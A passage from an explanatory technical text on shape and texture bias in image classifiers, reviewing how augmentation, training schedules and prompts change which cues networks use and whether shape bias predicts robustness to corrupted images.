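The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the network had become better at naming the shape in these images. It improved without training on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used.

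Colour distortion alone produced about 70% of the total gain in sketch accuracy, while the rise in shape bias from 0.36 to 0.62 brought less than one further point. Sketches mostly lack colour, so a network that had learned not to depend on colour may have made much of its improvement before it became strongly shape-biased.

### Training objective and architecture

ImageNet's labels, with their many dog breeds, might themselves encourage the use of texture. To test this, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared training with labels against four methods that train the main layers without them. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers with ImageNet labels. These are the results for ResNet-50:

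| How the main layers were trained | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.22 | 13.5 | 48.2 | 75.8 |
| Rotation (predict how far the picture was turned) | 0.32 | 14.2 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| Exemplar (match altered copies of a picture) | 0.14 | 7.5 | 44.7 | 41.8 |
| BigBiGAN (generate pictures and encode them) | 0.32 | 17.7 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
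| SimCLR (match altered copies, with colour distortion and blur) | 0.37 | 17.3 | 29.4 | 69.2 |
| With labels and SimCLR's augmentations | 0.40 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 76.3 |

With rotation, the network's shape bias rose almost entirely because it gave fewer texture answers. Its shape answers barely increased, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was poor.

SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the methods trained without labels, but a network trained with labels and the same augmentations scored higher (last two rows). Most of SimCLR's advantage over ordinary training therefore seems to come from its augmentations rather than from training without labels.

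Changing the architecture had mixed effects on shape bias. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 0.15, 0.37 and 0.20. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention left the score almost unchanged, at 0.20 with attention and 0.23 with convolution. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, even though the augmentations that raised shape bias most also lowered accuracy. These experiments predate most work on vision transformers, so they provide little evidence about them.

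### Information that the answer leaves out

A network that classifies images by texture may still have detected the shape. To test this, researchers recorded the internal values of two frozen ImageNet networks as they processed conflict images, then trained a linear classifier to predict the shape or the texture from them. Random guessing would be correct 6% of the time.

At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a linear classifier identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 66%. Near the end of ResNet-50, before the step that averages values over all positions, the figures were 66% for shape and 81% for texture. The classifier identified shape less accurately from the later layers of both networks. Some of the preference for texture therefore arises near the output, so fitting new final layers might change it. However, a network doesn't necessarily use a cue that a linear classifier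 can read from one of its layers.

Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, applied a similar method to augmentations. They made two altered versions of each photograph and trained a linear model to tell which was altered more strongly, based on a frozen network's internal values. With ResNet-18, the linear model was right on new images 100% of the time for brightness and contrast, 98% for saturation, 90% for zooming in and 81% for aspect ratio. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that worked directly from the pixels was right only 46% of the time for zooming in, so the network's layers had made scale much easier to detect.

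The information was strongest in the early layers and faded in later ones. A road-sign classifier could therefore give the same answer at noon and at dusk while its early layers still encode the difference in brightness.

### Variation in the photographs themselves

Augmentation simulates differences between real images, but it may simulate the wrong ones. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) began with random cropping, which both moves and resizes the object. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with each effect separately.

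| Augmentation | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5 |
| Crops of random size, always at the centre (scale only) | 67.8 |
| Crops of fixed size at random places (position only) | 67.9 |
| Shifts of up to 30% (position only) | 69.1 |
| Shifts of up to 30%, then random size | 69.3 |
| Standard random cropping | 70.1 |

Shifts alone provided about 86% of the gain from random cropping, even though a CNN applies the same filters at every position and should already cope well with shifts. The mix of crop sizes also mattered. When the range of sizes stayed the same but most crops were very small, accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost the level without augmentation.

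They then measured invariance inside the networks:

invariance = (b − d) / b

Here d is the distance between the internal values for an image and for its altered copy, and b is the same distance for two unrelated images. A score of 1 means the alteration did not change the internal values. Training on ImageNet, even without augmentation, made the networks more invariant to shifts and to changes of colour and lighting, but less invariant to rotation. Adding random crops and flips increased invariance to shifts only slightly and barely affected invariance to scale. An augmentation can therefore raise accuracy by several points without making the model much more invariant to the property it varies.

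To find out how the photographs themselves differ, Bouchacourt and colleagues took pairs of images from the same class and tested whether altering one made it more like the other. For images x₁ and x₂ and an alteration T, they computed

change = [sim(f(x₁), f(T(x₂))) − sim(f(x₁), f(x₂))] / sim(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f gives the network's internal values and sim is their similarity. If two photographs of a dog have a similarity of 0.50, and brightening one raises it to 0.52, the change is +4%. This would suggest that lighting is one of the ways in which pictures of that dog differ.

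No alteration consistently helped across all classes. The best single alteration for the whole collection increased similarity by 0.02% on average, but choosing the best one for each class increased it by 3.4%. Rotation worked best for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which makes sense because cloth has no right way up. Of the best alterations, 78% changed appearance, such as colour or brightness, and 22% changed geometry. Standard cropping and flipping therefore leave out much of the variation that the search found.

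The network used to measure similarity may explain part of this result, because an alteration that strongly affects its internal values has more room to increase similarity. The search also tried only a fixed set of simple alterations, which can't turn a dog's head or open its mouth. Choosing augmentations separately for each class didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Road-sign engineers could run the same search on their own images, but it can only find variation that those images contain, so it would not reveal that the German benchmark has no images taken at dusk.

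### The developmental visual diet

Making a cue less available early in training can also influence what a network learns. Lu and colleagues did this with their developmental visual diet, which imitates the development of human vision from birth to age 25 and produced the near-human shape-bias scores reported earlier. They fitted curves to published measurements of people's eyesight, then used the curves to alter the training images in three ways.

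For sharpness, they applied Gaussian blur of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · v)

where w is the image width in pixels and v is visual acuity, written as a fraction. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at the normal adult 20/20.

For colour, they mixed a greyscale copy with the original:

image at age t = (1 − S_t) · greyscale + S_t · colour

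The colour sensitivity S_t rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

For contrast, they split the image into waves with the Fourier transform and deleted every wave weaker than a threshold:

threshold at age t = P_max · β · (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the strength of the image's strongest wave, C_t is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls.

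The strong, balanced and mild versions advanced by one, two and four months of age, respectively, per pass through the training images, so the mild version left the blurred early stages soonest. The team trained all networks, including the ordinary ones used for comparison, without very small crops because it expected such crops to hinder the learning of shape.

To find out which ingredient mattered, they trained the balanced version with different combinations:

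| Alterations used | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast clearly had the largest effect, though earlier studies of infant-like training had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues write in their methods that contrast alone matched the full programme, but it scored only 0.73, well below the full programme's 0.85. They trained each combination only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

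The diet's contrast step deletes the weak waves, which carry much of the surface detail, and keeps the strong ones, which carry the object's overall structure. An ordinary contrast augmentation weakens all the waves by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged, so it is unlikely to produce the same result.

The order of the stages also mattered. When the team applied the same alterations in a shuffled order, the network gave fewer shape answers and more texture answers in the middle and later parts of training. This held across three training runs.

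The balanced network was also more robust than the ordinary network to most of 16 kinds of image degradation. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate under other losses of image quality, such as missing pixels. Under three kinds of adversarial attack at their strongest setting, its accuracy was 40%, 32% and 39%, compared with 17%, 13% and 11% for the ordinary network. Training with the contrast step alone improved robustness more than training with only blur or only colour changes.

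The blur results are the least surprising, because the network was trained on many blurred images. It wasn't trained on noisy images, so its improvement on them is better evidence of a more general effect. The network may have improved on noise because learning from the strongest waves made it depend less on the weak ones, which noise disrupts most easily. If so, it could have become more robust for a reason other than its use of shape.

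The team also tested whether the networks could recognize a shape formed by the arrangement of a scene, such as market stalls that together look like a cat. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 9% of the images, the mild version in 16% and the strong version in 36%. A network trained on repainted photographs named it in only 14%, despite its high shape bias on conflict images. The strong version's gain thus extends beyond the conflict test.

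### How augmentation changes internal representations

Two networks with the same accuracy can represent images quite differently. He, Williams and Harvey (2026) measured this difference in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, using 10,000 unaltered test images, mostly from CIFAR-10.

At a chosen layer, each image produces a list of values that one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions, so the whole test set forms a cloud of points. To compare two networks, the researchers centre both clouds, scale them to the same size and rotate one until it matches the other as closely as possible. The distance between them is then

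ρ = arccos( Σ_m a_m · b_m )

where a_m and b_m are the positions of image m in the two aligned clouds. A distance of zero means that the images have the same arrangement in both networks. (The paper calls this arrangement a "shape", but it has nothing to do with the shapes of objects.)

As the team strengthened an augmentation, the arrangement moved along a fairly smooth path. The path was regular enough that a linear model could use a network's response to clean images alone to estimate how much noise, or how large a noisy patch, the network had been trained with. Different augmentations moved the arrangement in different directions, with angles of roughly 60° to 81° between their paths. Random directions in so large a space would be almost exactly 90° apart, so the augmentations share some effects.

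Retraining the same network from different random starting weights also changes the arrangement, and the size of that change is a baseline for judging the effect of augmentation. For noise added to a patch of the image, augmentation had a larger effect than the starting weights only once the noise strength reached about 0.2. Below that strength, someone comparing just two networks could easily mistake chance for an effect of augmentation. The same caution applies to small differences between networks trained only once, such as some of those in the developmental experiments.

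The angles also had a practical use. When He and colleagues averaged the predictions of networks trained with two different augmentations, accuracy tended to improve more for pairs whose paths lay further apart. They could not have identified these complementary pairs from the accuracy of each network alone. But the method doesn't identify the cue behind a change. If training on bent signs moves a network's representation a long way, the engineers still need to test it with altered contours to find out whether it has become less sensitive to bends.

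### Changing the cue with a prompt

All of these methods change a model's weights, but in a vision-language model, a different question can also change which cue the model uses. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the cue-conflict images and asked them to choose the best description from the 16 categories. With a neutral question, shape bias ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, well above an ordinary ResNet-50's but below people's.

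They then asked the models to identify either the shape or the texture, and had a language model repeatedly write new prompts using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most closely studied model, shape bias ranged from about 0.49 to 0.72 depending on the prompt, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. Prompts asking for texture usually had more effect than prompts asking for shape, perhaps because the models were already biased towards shape.

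The prompts shifted the models' answers only within a limited range. Even with prompts written to favour texture, about half of the matching answers followed shape. Similarly, people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 0.70. The automatic search chose its prompts using the test images, so the range might be smaller on new images. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may respond differently.

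In these models, an image encoder passes its output to a language model, which produces the answer. The encoder's output evidently contains information about both cues, since changing the prompt can change the answer for the same image. In the three models where Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect the probabilities, the language model nearly always assigned almost all of the probability to one option. In one of them, the option matching the conflicting cue was usually not even the second most probable. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the model detected only one cue.

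Prompts also shifted the balance between coarse and fine detail, but less. When images combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, the share of answers that followed the low frequencies ranged from 33% to 39% in one model and from 49% to 55% in another, depending on the prompt.

A shape-bias score for a vision-language model therefore describes the model together with its prompt. If the road-sign team used such a model, they would have to measure its sensitivity with the exact prompt and list of answers used in the car, and again whenever the prompt changed. An ordinary classifier has no prompt, so its response to a given image changes only if its weights or preprocessing change.

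## Whether relying on shape makes a model more robust

Many researchers want networks to rely more on shape because they expect such networks to cope better with noise, blur and bad weather. Geirhos and colleagues gave the best-known version of the argument:

1. People recognise objects mainly by shape, and they cope well with distorted images.
2. Training a CNN on images with uninformative textures makes it rely more on shape and also makes it more robust.
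3. Relying on shape therefore makes a recogniser robust.

Relying on shape could plausibly make a model more robust because noise, rain and snow easily disturb a fine surface pattern, while the overall shape stays fairly stable. The idea spread quickly, and *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) raised the question of whether texture bias might be a common cause of failures under corruption, adversarial attack and other changes to the images.

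But the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps. People differ from networks in many ways besides their use of shape, and the training in step 2 could have increased both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

The evidence for step 2 comes from Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. This kept the objects' shapes but replaced their textures with ones unrelated to the class. To check this, they used a BagNet limited to pieces 9 pixels wide. Its top five answers included the correct label 70% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10% when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. A ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, scored 93% and 79%.

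They measured robustness partly with ImageNet-C, a collection of test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Its usual score compares a network's error rate E on each corruption c with that of AlexNet, an early CNN:

mean corruption error = 100 × the average over c of E_network(c) / E_AlexNet(c)

Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues later measured the shape-bias scores in the last two rows on these same networks.

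| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.22 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.81 | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 0.37 | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs alone | 0.23 | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on both kinds of image lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions, although none of them had appeared in training. This is the main evidence that repainted images improve robustness. But the network with by far the highest shape bias did no better on average than the ordinary one. It handled noise better, but did worse on three of the four kinds of blur and much worse on changes of brightness. In the last row, further training on photographs brought shape bias almost back to its starting level, yet about 40% of the improvement in corruption error remained, which is also hard to explain if robustness comes from shape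 bias.

How robust the repainted-only network looks depends on the measure. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) later reported its accuracy on corrupted images as 39.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's 41.1%. But its accuracy on clean images was much lower to begin with, so it retained 66% of that accuracy, while the ordinary network retained only 54%. A driver would care more about the first comparison, because it gives the share of corrupted images the network classifies correctly.

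The repainted-only network did better in another test by Geirhos and colleagues, which used noise, contrast changes and other distortions at increasing strengths. It beat the ordinary network on almost every distortion except blur. That test had only 16 broad categories, which may take less surface detail to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Raising shape bias without varied styles

Repainting makes texture useless for identifying the class, which encourages the network to use shape, but it also exposes the network to a great variety of appearances. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) set out to separate these two effects. To encourage the use of shape without varying the style, they chose edge maps as training images. These are black-and-white drawings of the contours that a separate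 network finds in a photograph.

They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, each starting with the images in the first column below. All but the photograph-only network then had a second stage of training that mixed in ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The shape and texture columns give the number of answers of each kind on 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

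| Training images | Varied styles | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | Yes | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | No | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | Yes | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | Yes | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | Yes | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

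Both explanations predict the same result for repainted photographs, because training on them increases both the use of shape and the variety of styles. They predict different results for edge maps. The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the photograph network, so it should have been much more robust if relying on shape were enough. Instead, its accuracy on corrupted images was almost three points lower. Training on the blended images in the last row led to fewer shape answers than training on repainted photographs, but slightly higher accuracy.

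Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles improve robustness and that the rise in shape bias is mostly a by-product. Two further results support this conclusion. Styles taken from other photographs in the same collection worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. A DenseNet-121 (another CNN) trained on photographs blended with plain edge maps reached 65.0% accuracy on corrupted images, little better than the 62.7% it reached with photographs alone. With repainted edge maps in the blend, it reached 79.0%.

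The comparison between edge maps and repainted photographs is less reliable than the first table suggests. In two of the four other networks tested, edge maps led to fewer shape answers than repainted photographs did. A more consistent pattern appears between pairs of networks that differ only in whether the first stage used repainted photographs or edge maps. Both networks in each pair have the same second stage, on repainted and ordinary photographs. The counts below are out of 400 conflict images, or 880 in the last row.

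| Network | Shape answers, repainted first | Shape answers, edge maps first | Corruption accuracy, repainted first (%) | Corruption accuracy, edge maps first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different normalisation | 151 | 169 | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 141 | 209 | 78.2 | 72.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 154 | 219 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 189 | 212 | 72.2 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-18, 200 classes | 273 | 337 | 52.4 | 47.7 |

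In every case, starting with edge maps led to more shape answers and lower accuracy on corrupted images than starting with repainted photographs.

However, a network trained on the thin, sharp lines of edge maps could come to depend on detail that blur softens and noise obscures, which could cancel any benefit from using the overall outline. The experiment therefore shows that giving more shape answers in the conflict test isn't enough to make a network robust, but it doesn't rule out that relying on some kinds of shape helps.

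Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network already has the features it needs. They froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and adjusted only the numbers its normalisation layers use to rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Adjusting these numbers on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43% to 77%, and adjusting them on repainted photographs raised shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network apparently had features that survive blur and features that carry shape, but gave both little weight. The blur result doesn't show whether the network would be robust to unfamiliar corruptions, because they tuned it on the same corruption they tested.

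### Forty-eight versions of one network

If shape bias made networks robust, we would expect it to predict which networks generalise well. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, which used no images from outside ImageNet. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because a newer design might increase shape bias and robustness for separate reasons.

They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and images that show the objects in another form, such as sketches, as well as under a weak adversarial attack. These are the results for six of the networks, in per cent except for shape bias. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

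| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 18.4 |
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Random noise | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 40.4 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 52.6 |
| Repainted photographs only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 12.3 |

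DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues developed, and AugMix are augmentations that disturb an image's surface while preserving its content. The network trained with both had the best results of all 48 networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The network trained with noise had almost the same shape bias as that network but scored 15 points lower on ImageNet-C. The modern recipe made a network considerably more robust than the ordinary one while slightly lowering its shape bias.

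Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias was moderately correlated with accuracy on sketches, renditions and repainted photographs, but not significantly correlated with the other three measures. Part of this correlation may come from the design of the tests, because repainted photographs and the conflict images used to measure shape bias both replace an object's natural texture.

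In the adversarially trained networks, by contrast, shape bias kept rising as the alterations in training became stronger, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. One network with a shape bias of 0.45 reached 66.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 52.6% for the one at 0.72. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) offers an explanation for these networks' robustness that doesn't depend on shape, which is that their smooth filters block noise in individual pixels before it can spread. The paper also reports that the hidden units don't strongly favour shape or texture, but detect simple features that serve both.

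Gavrikov and Keuper found similar results for other differences between people and networks. Across all the networks, reliance on low frequencies correlated with resistance to attacks but with little else. Networks that could recognise some images from high frequencies alone tended to do better on every kind of test except attacks, although even the best recognised only 9% of such images. Networks with a narrower critical band, the range of frequencies where noise disrupts recognition, tended to do better on ordinary and corrupted images but worse under attack. No single measure predicted performance on all four kinds of test.

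### One network, several kinds of robustness

These studies use "robust" to mean different things, and a change in training can improve accuracy on one kind of image while reducing it on another. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) divides its unusual test images into a style group and a noise group. Across networks trained with different data augmentations, accuracy usually rose with shape bias on the style group and fell on the noise group. The trend is approximate because the paper fits smooth curves to a modest number of networks, but the noise group is a clear example of more shape-biased networks doing worse.

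This differs from the original Stylized-ImageNet results, where the most shape-biased network did better on noise and worse on blur. Repainting has different side effects from the later study's augmentations, which may explain the disagreement. An engineer can't tell from a classifier's higher shape bias whether it will handle noise.

The ranking changes again on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are naturally hard to classify. Gavrikov and Keuper found large gains there only among networks with a strong texture bias. The modern recipe reached 16.7% accuracy, while DeepAugment with AugMix, the best method for corrupted images, reached 3.9%.

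In some work, shape and robustness are linked by definition. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) uses "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures in conflict images. A network with a high shape bias is robust in this sense because the conflict test measures both properties, but it could still fail on foggy images.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

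All of these comparisons use the conflict test. Kim and colleagues instead used REFINED-BIAS, which scores separately how well a network uses shape and texture. Across their 32 ResNet-50s, networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to score higher on both.

The old score can miss large differences between networks. One of these networks, trained with a modern recipe, had a shape sensitivity of 0.85 and a texture sensitivity of 0.68, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for the ordinary network. Yet the two had nearly the same shape bias in the conflict test, 0.20 and 0.22. The modern network was much better at recognising shapes, but it was also better at recognising textures, so the ratio barely changed.

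Kim and colleagues also used their test to explain why earlier studies disagreed about how a preference for shape relates to ordinary accuracy. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to classify conflict images by texture, whereas a comparison between architectures suggested that the more accurate ones tended to classify them by shape. On REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

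Among CNN architectures, however, higher sensitivity to shape came with lower sensitivity to texture. BagNet-33, with its small windows, scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, while the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.64 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues suggest that the balance depends on the size of the image region that can influence a single value inside the network. A larger region lets the network combine distant contours.

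These results concern accuracy on ordinary photographs, not robustness. But Gavrikov and Keuper published ImageNet-C scores for what appear to be the same networks, so one can compare the two sets of figures. For the 20 networks without adversarial training that appear in both studies, a rough calculation gives these rank correlations:

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
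| Shape sensitivity | 0.55 |
| Texture sensitivity | 0.09 |
| Shape bias in the conflict test | 0.34 |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 0.54 |

With 20 networks, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The correlation between shape sensitivity and robustness is higher than that, so the new score supports the claim more than the old one did. But ordinary accuracy predicts robustness just as well, and networks with high shape sensitivity also tend to be accurate. Controlling for ordinary accuracy lowers the correlation with shape sensitivity to about 0.25. The correlation may arise because networks that are better in general do better on both contour drawings and corrupted photographs.

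Networks trained on the developmental visual diet of Lu and colleagues (2025) rely more on shape and are more robust. But the training may also have made them less dependent on easily disrupted detail, so the results are ambiguous in the same way as those from Stylized-ImageNet.

### Changing the label instead of the image

Comparing many trained networks can show that shape use and robustness are correlated. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers have to vary how much one kind of network relies on shape and keep everything else as similar as possible. The edge-map experiment comes close, but edge maps look very different from repainted photographs, so the networks differed in their training images as well as in their use of shape.

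Three of the 48 ResNet-50s provide a cleaner comparison. Their training included images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. These images were labeled by shape for one network, by texture for another and by both for the third.

| Label follows | Shape bias | Photographs (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such images | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
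| Shape | 0.28 | 76.2 | 47.6 | 40.6 |
| Texture | 0.20 | 75.3 | 41.8 | 36.8 |
| Both | 0.26 | 76.9 | 48.3 | 40.8 |

Varying the surfaces raised accuracy on corrupted images by more than six points when the label followed the shape, but barely improved robustness when it followed the texture. This complicates the conclusion that varied styles alone improve robustness, because they helped substantially only when the labels also trained the network to recognise shape.

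The last row shows that the network could gain this benefit while still using texture. With labels that followed both cues, it was about as robust as with shape labels alone, and slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs. The study includes only one network of each kind, so the small differences between these two rows could be due to chance.

Together with the edge-map results, this suggests that learning to recognise an object under many different surfaces improves robustness, but learning to recognise bare contours does not. For the road-sign classifier, training on signs with varied dirt and fading, with their labels unchanged, would be closer to the successful training than using line drawings of signs. A higher shape bias afterwards would not show that the augmentation had made the classifier more robust.

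## Testing whether an augmentation targets the right variation

Suppose the road-sign engineers add dirty copies of signs to the training set, and the new classifier makes fewer mistakes. It may have learned to tolerate dirt, or the improvement could come from longer training, the general benefit of more varied pictures, or luck. To tell these explanations apart, the engineers need to train several classifiers and test each on several kinds of image.

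### The procedure

1. Name the variation precisely enough that someone could go out and photograph it. "Dirt on the face of the sign, with the outline intact" will do. "Poor condition" won't, because it also covers bent plates.
2. Train the classifier without the new augmentation, with it, and with an equally strong augmentation that acts on another dimension, such as colour. The colour version is the control.
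3. Give all versions the same starting weights, the same other augmentations and the same number of training images in total. Equal numbers of passes through the data would be unfair, because adding three altered copies of each image makes every pass four times as long.
4. Repeat each version with several random seeds. A seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, such as the order of the images.
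5. Measure sensitivity to the named variation on artificial copies, made with different textures from those used in training.
6. Measure accuracy on real photographs that show the variation.
7. Measure accuracy under unrelated variations, and on clean images class by class, since an augmentation can harm a few classes while the average rises.

The strengths of different variations have no common unit, so "equally strong" needs a definition. The engineers could adjust the colour change until the classifier trained without augmentation makes as many errors on recoloured signs as on retextured ones. If that classifier hardly responds to colour, this would require extreme colour changes, and the engineers could instead match the two augmentations by how often people fail to recognise the altered signs.

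Some tests need more training seeds than others. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports results for the same small network trained ten times on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation. Its error under one kind of noise averaged 42.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so two runs that differed only in their seed could easily be seven points apart. Under circular blur, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points.

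### An invented example

The table shows the road-sign classifier's error rates in per cent. All the numbers in this example are invented, and each represents an average over several seeds.

| Training | Clean | Retextured | Bent | Foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new augmentation | 5 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| Texture augmentation | 5 | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Colour control | 5 | 29 | 20 | 17 |

The effect over the control is

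effect = error with the control − error with the texture augmentation

The effect is 29 − 14 = 15 points for retextured signs, 17 − 18 = −1 point for foggy signs, and zero for clean and bent signs. A comparison with the first row would have given 16 points for retextured signs, but one of those points came from the colour augmentation, which does not change texture.

Sensitivity shows the same pattern. Retexturing lowers the original classifier's accuracy by 25 points (from 5% to 30% error) and the control's by 24, but lowers the accuracy of the classifier with texture augmentation by only 9. The one-point loss in fog means little, because with 1,000 foggy test signs each error rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

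So far the augmentation looks well aimed, but every retextured sign came out of a computer. The engineers now photograph signs that are really dirty. Here are two ways the results could turn out:

| Error on real dirty signs | No new augmentation | Texture augmentation | Colour control | Effect over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 24 | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| Case B | 24 | 24 | 23 | −1 |

In case A, the augmentation does what the engineers wanted. In case B, the classifier has learned to tolerate the software's textures but not dirt, so the 15-point gain has no value on the road. The first table is the same in both cases, so more testing on similar artificial signs would not have revealed the difference.

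The test also needs enough photographs. With 100 dirty signs, the 8-point effect in case A has a standard error of about 5.5 points from the choice of signs alone, so it could be due to chance. With 500, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. Asking people to label the photographs is also useful because it can show whether the mud hides the symbol, in which case no augmentation will recover it.

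### How much the training resembles the test

Case B is also familiar in research on corruptions, but it is easier to miss there because both training and test images are artificial. Developers normally leave the test corruptions out of their augmentations to keep the test fair, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this isn't enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic type of transformation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The training software overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred.

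To measure such resemblances, they needed a way to compare transformations. They took an ordinary trained network and recorded the values in its last hidden layer, just before the output. If f̂(x) stands for those values when the network processes image x, then the description of a transformation t is

f(t) = the average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

This is the average change that t produces inside the network. Two transformations that affect pictures in similar ways get similar descriptions, even if their code has nothing in common.

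An augmentation usually makes random choices, so it produces many different transformations. So does a corruption. The Minimal Sample Distance compares the two:

MSD = min over a in A of | f(a) − f̄_c |

Here A is a random sample of the transformations that the augmentation produces, f̄_c is the average description of the corruption, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. In the main experiment, A contained 100,000 transformations. The formula uses only the one closest to the average corruption.

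The minimum distance uses only the closest sample and ignores the other 99,999. Suppose that descriptions were single numbers, the corruption was at 10, and an augmentation produced transformations at 10 in 5% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The average augmentation would be at 0.5, a distance of 9.5 from the corruption, but the minimum distance would be zero. Which distance better predicts the network's errors depends on how many relevant examples the network needs.

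A network seems to need very few training images that resemble a corruption to become robust to it. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no noise was left, and the minimum distance also stayed low. Comparing averages would also penalise a broad augmentation that covers many corruptions, since its average need not be close to any of them.

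### Distance and error

For the main test, the team combined nine basic transformations in all 512 possible ways and trained a network with each combination. They compared each combination's distance from 15 corruptions with the network's errors on them. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the corruptions, so combinations closer to a corruption generally gave lower errors on it. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.27 for brightness, which may vary too much between ordinary photographs for the measure to capture.

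This kind of correlation could simply reflect breadth, since a broad combination is more likely to produce something close to a given corruption and might also improve training for unrelated reasons. Another of their experiments addresses this fairly well. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, ranked them by distance from the test corruptions, and trained networks on subsets of equal size. Training on the closest transformations gave about one point more accuracy than AugMix itself, while training on the most distant ones gave about five points less. The number of transformations can't explain this gap, because it was the same in each subset.

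In the same experiment, training on the most useful transformations all the time was only slightly better than training on them occasionally. A road-sign team that adds bends to a training set already full of dirt and glare should therefore lose little robustness to dirt, as long as some dirty copies remain.

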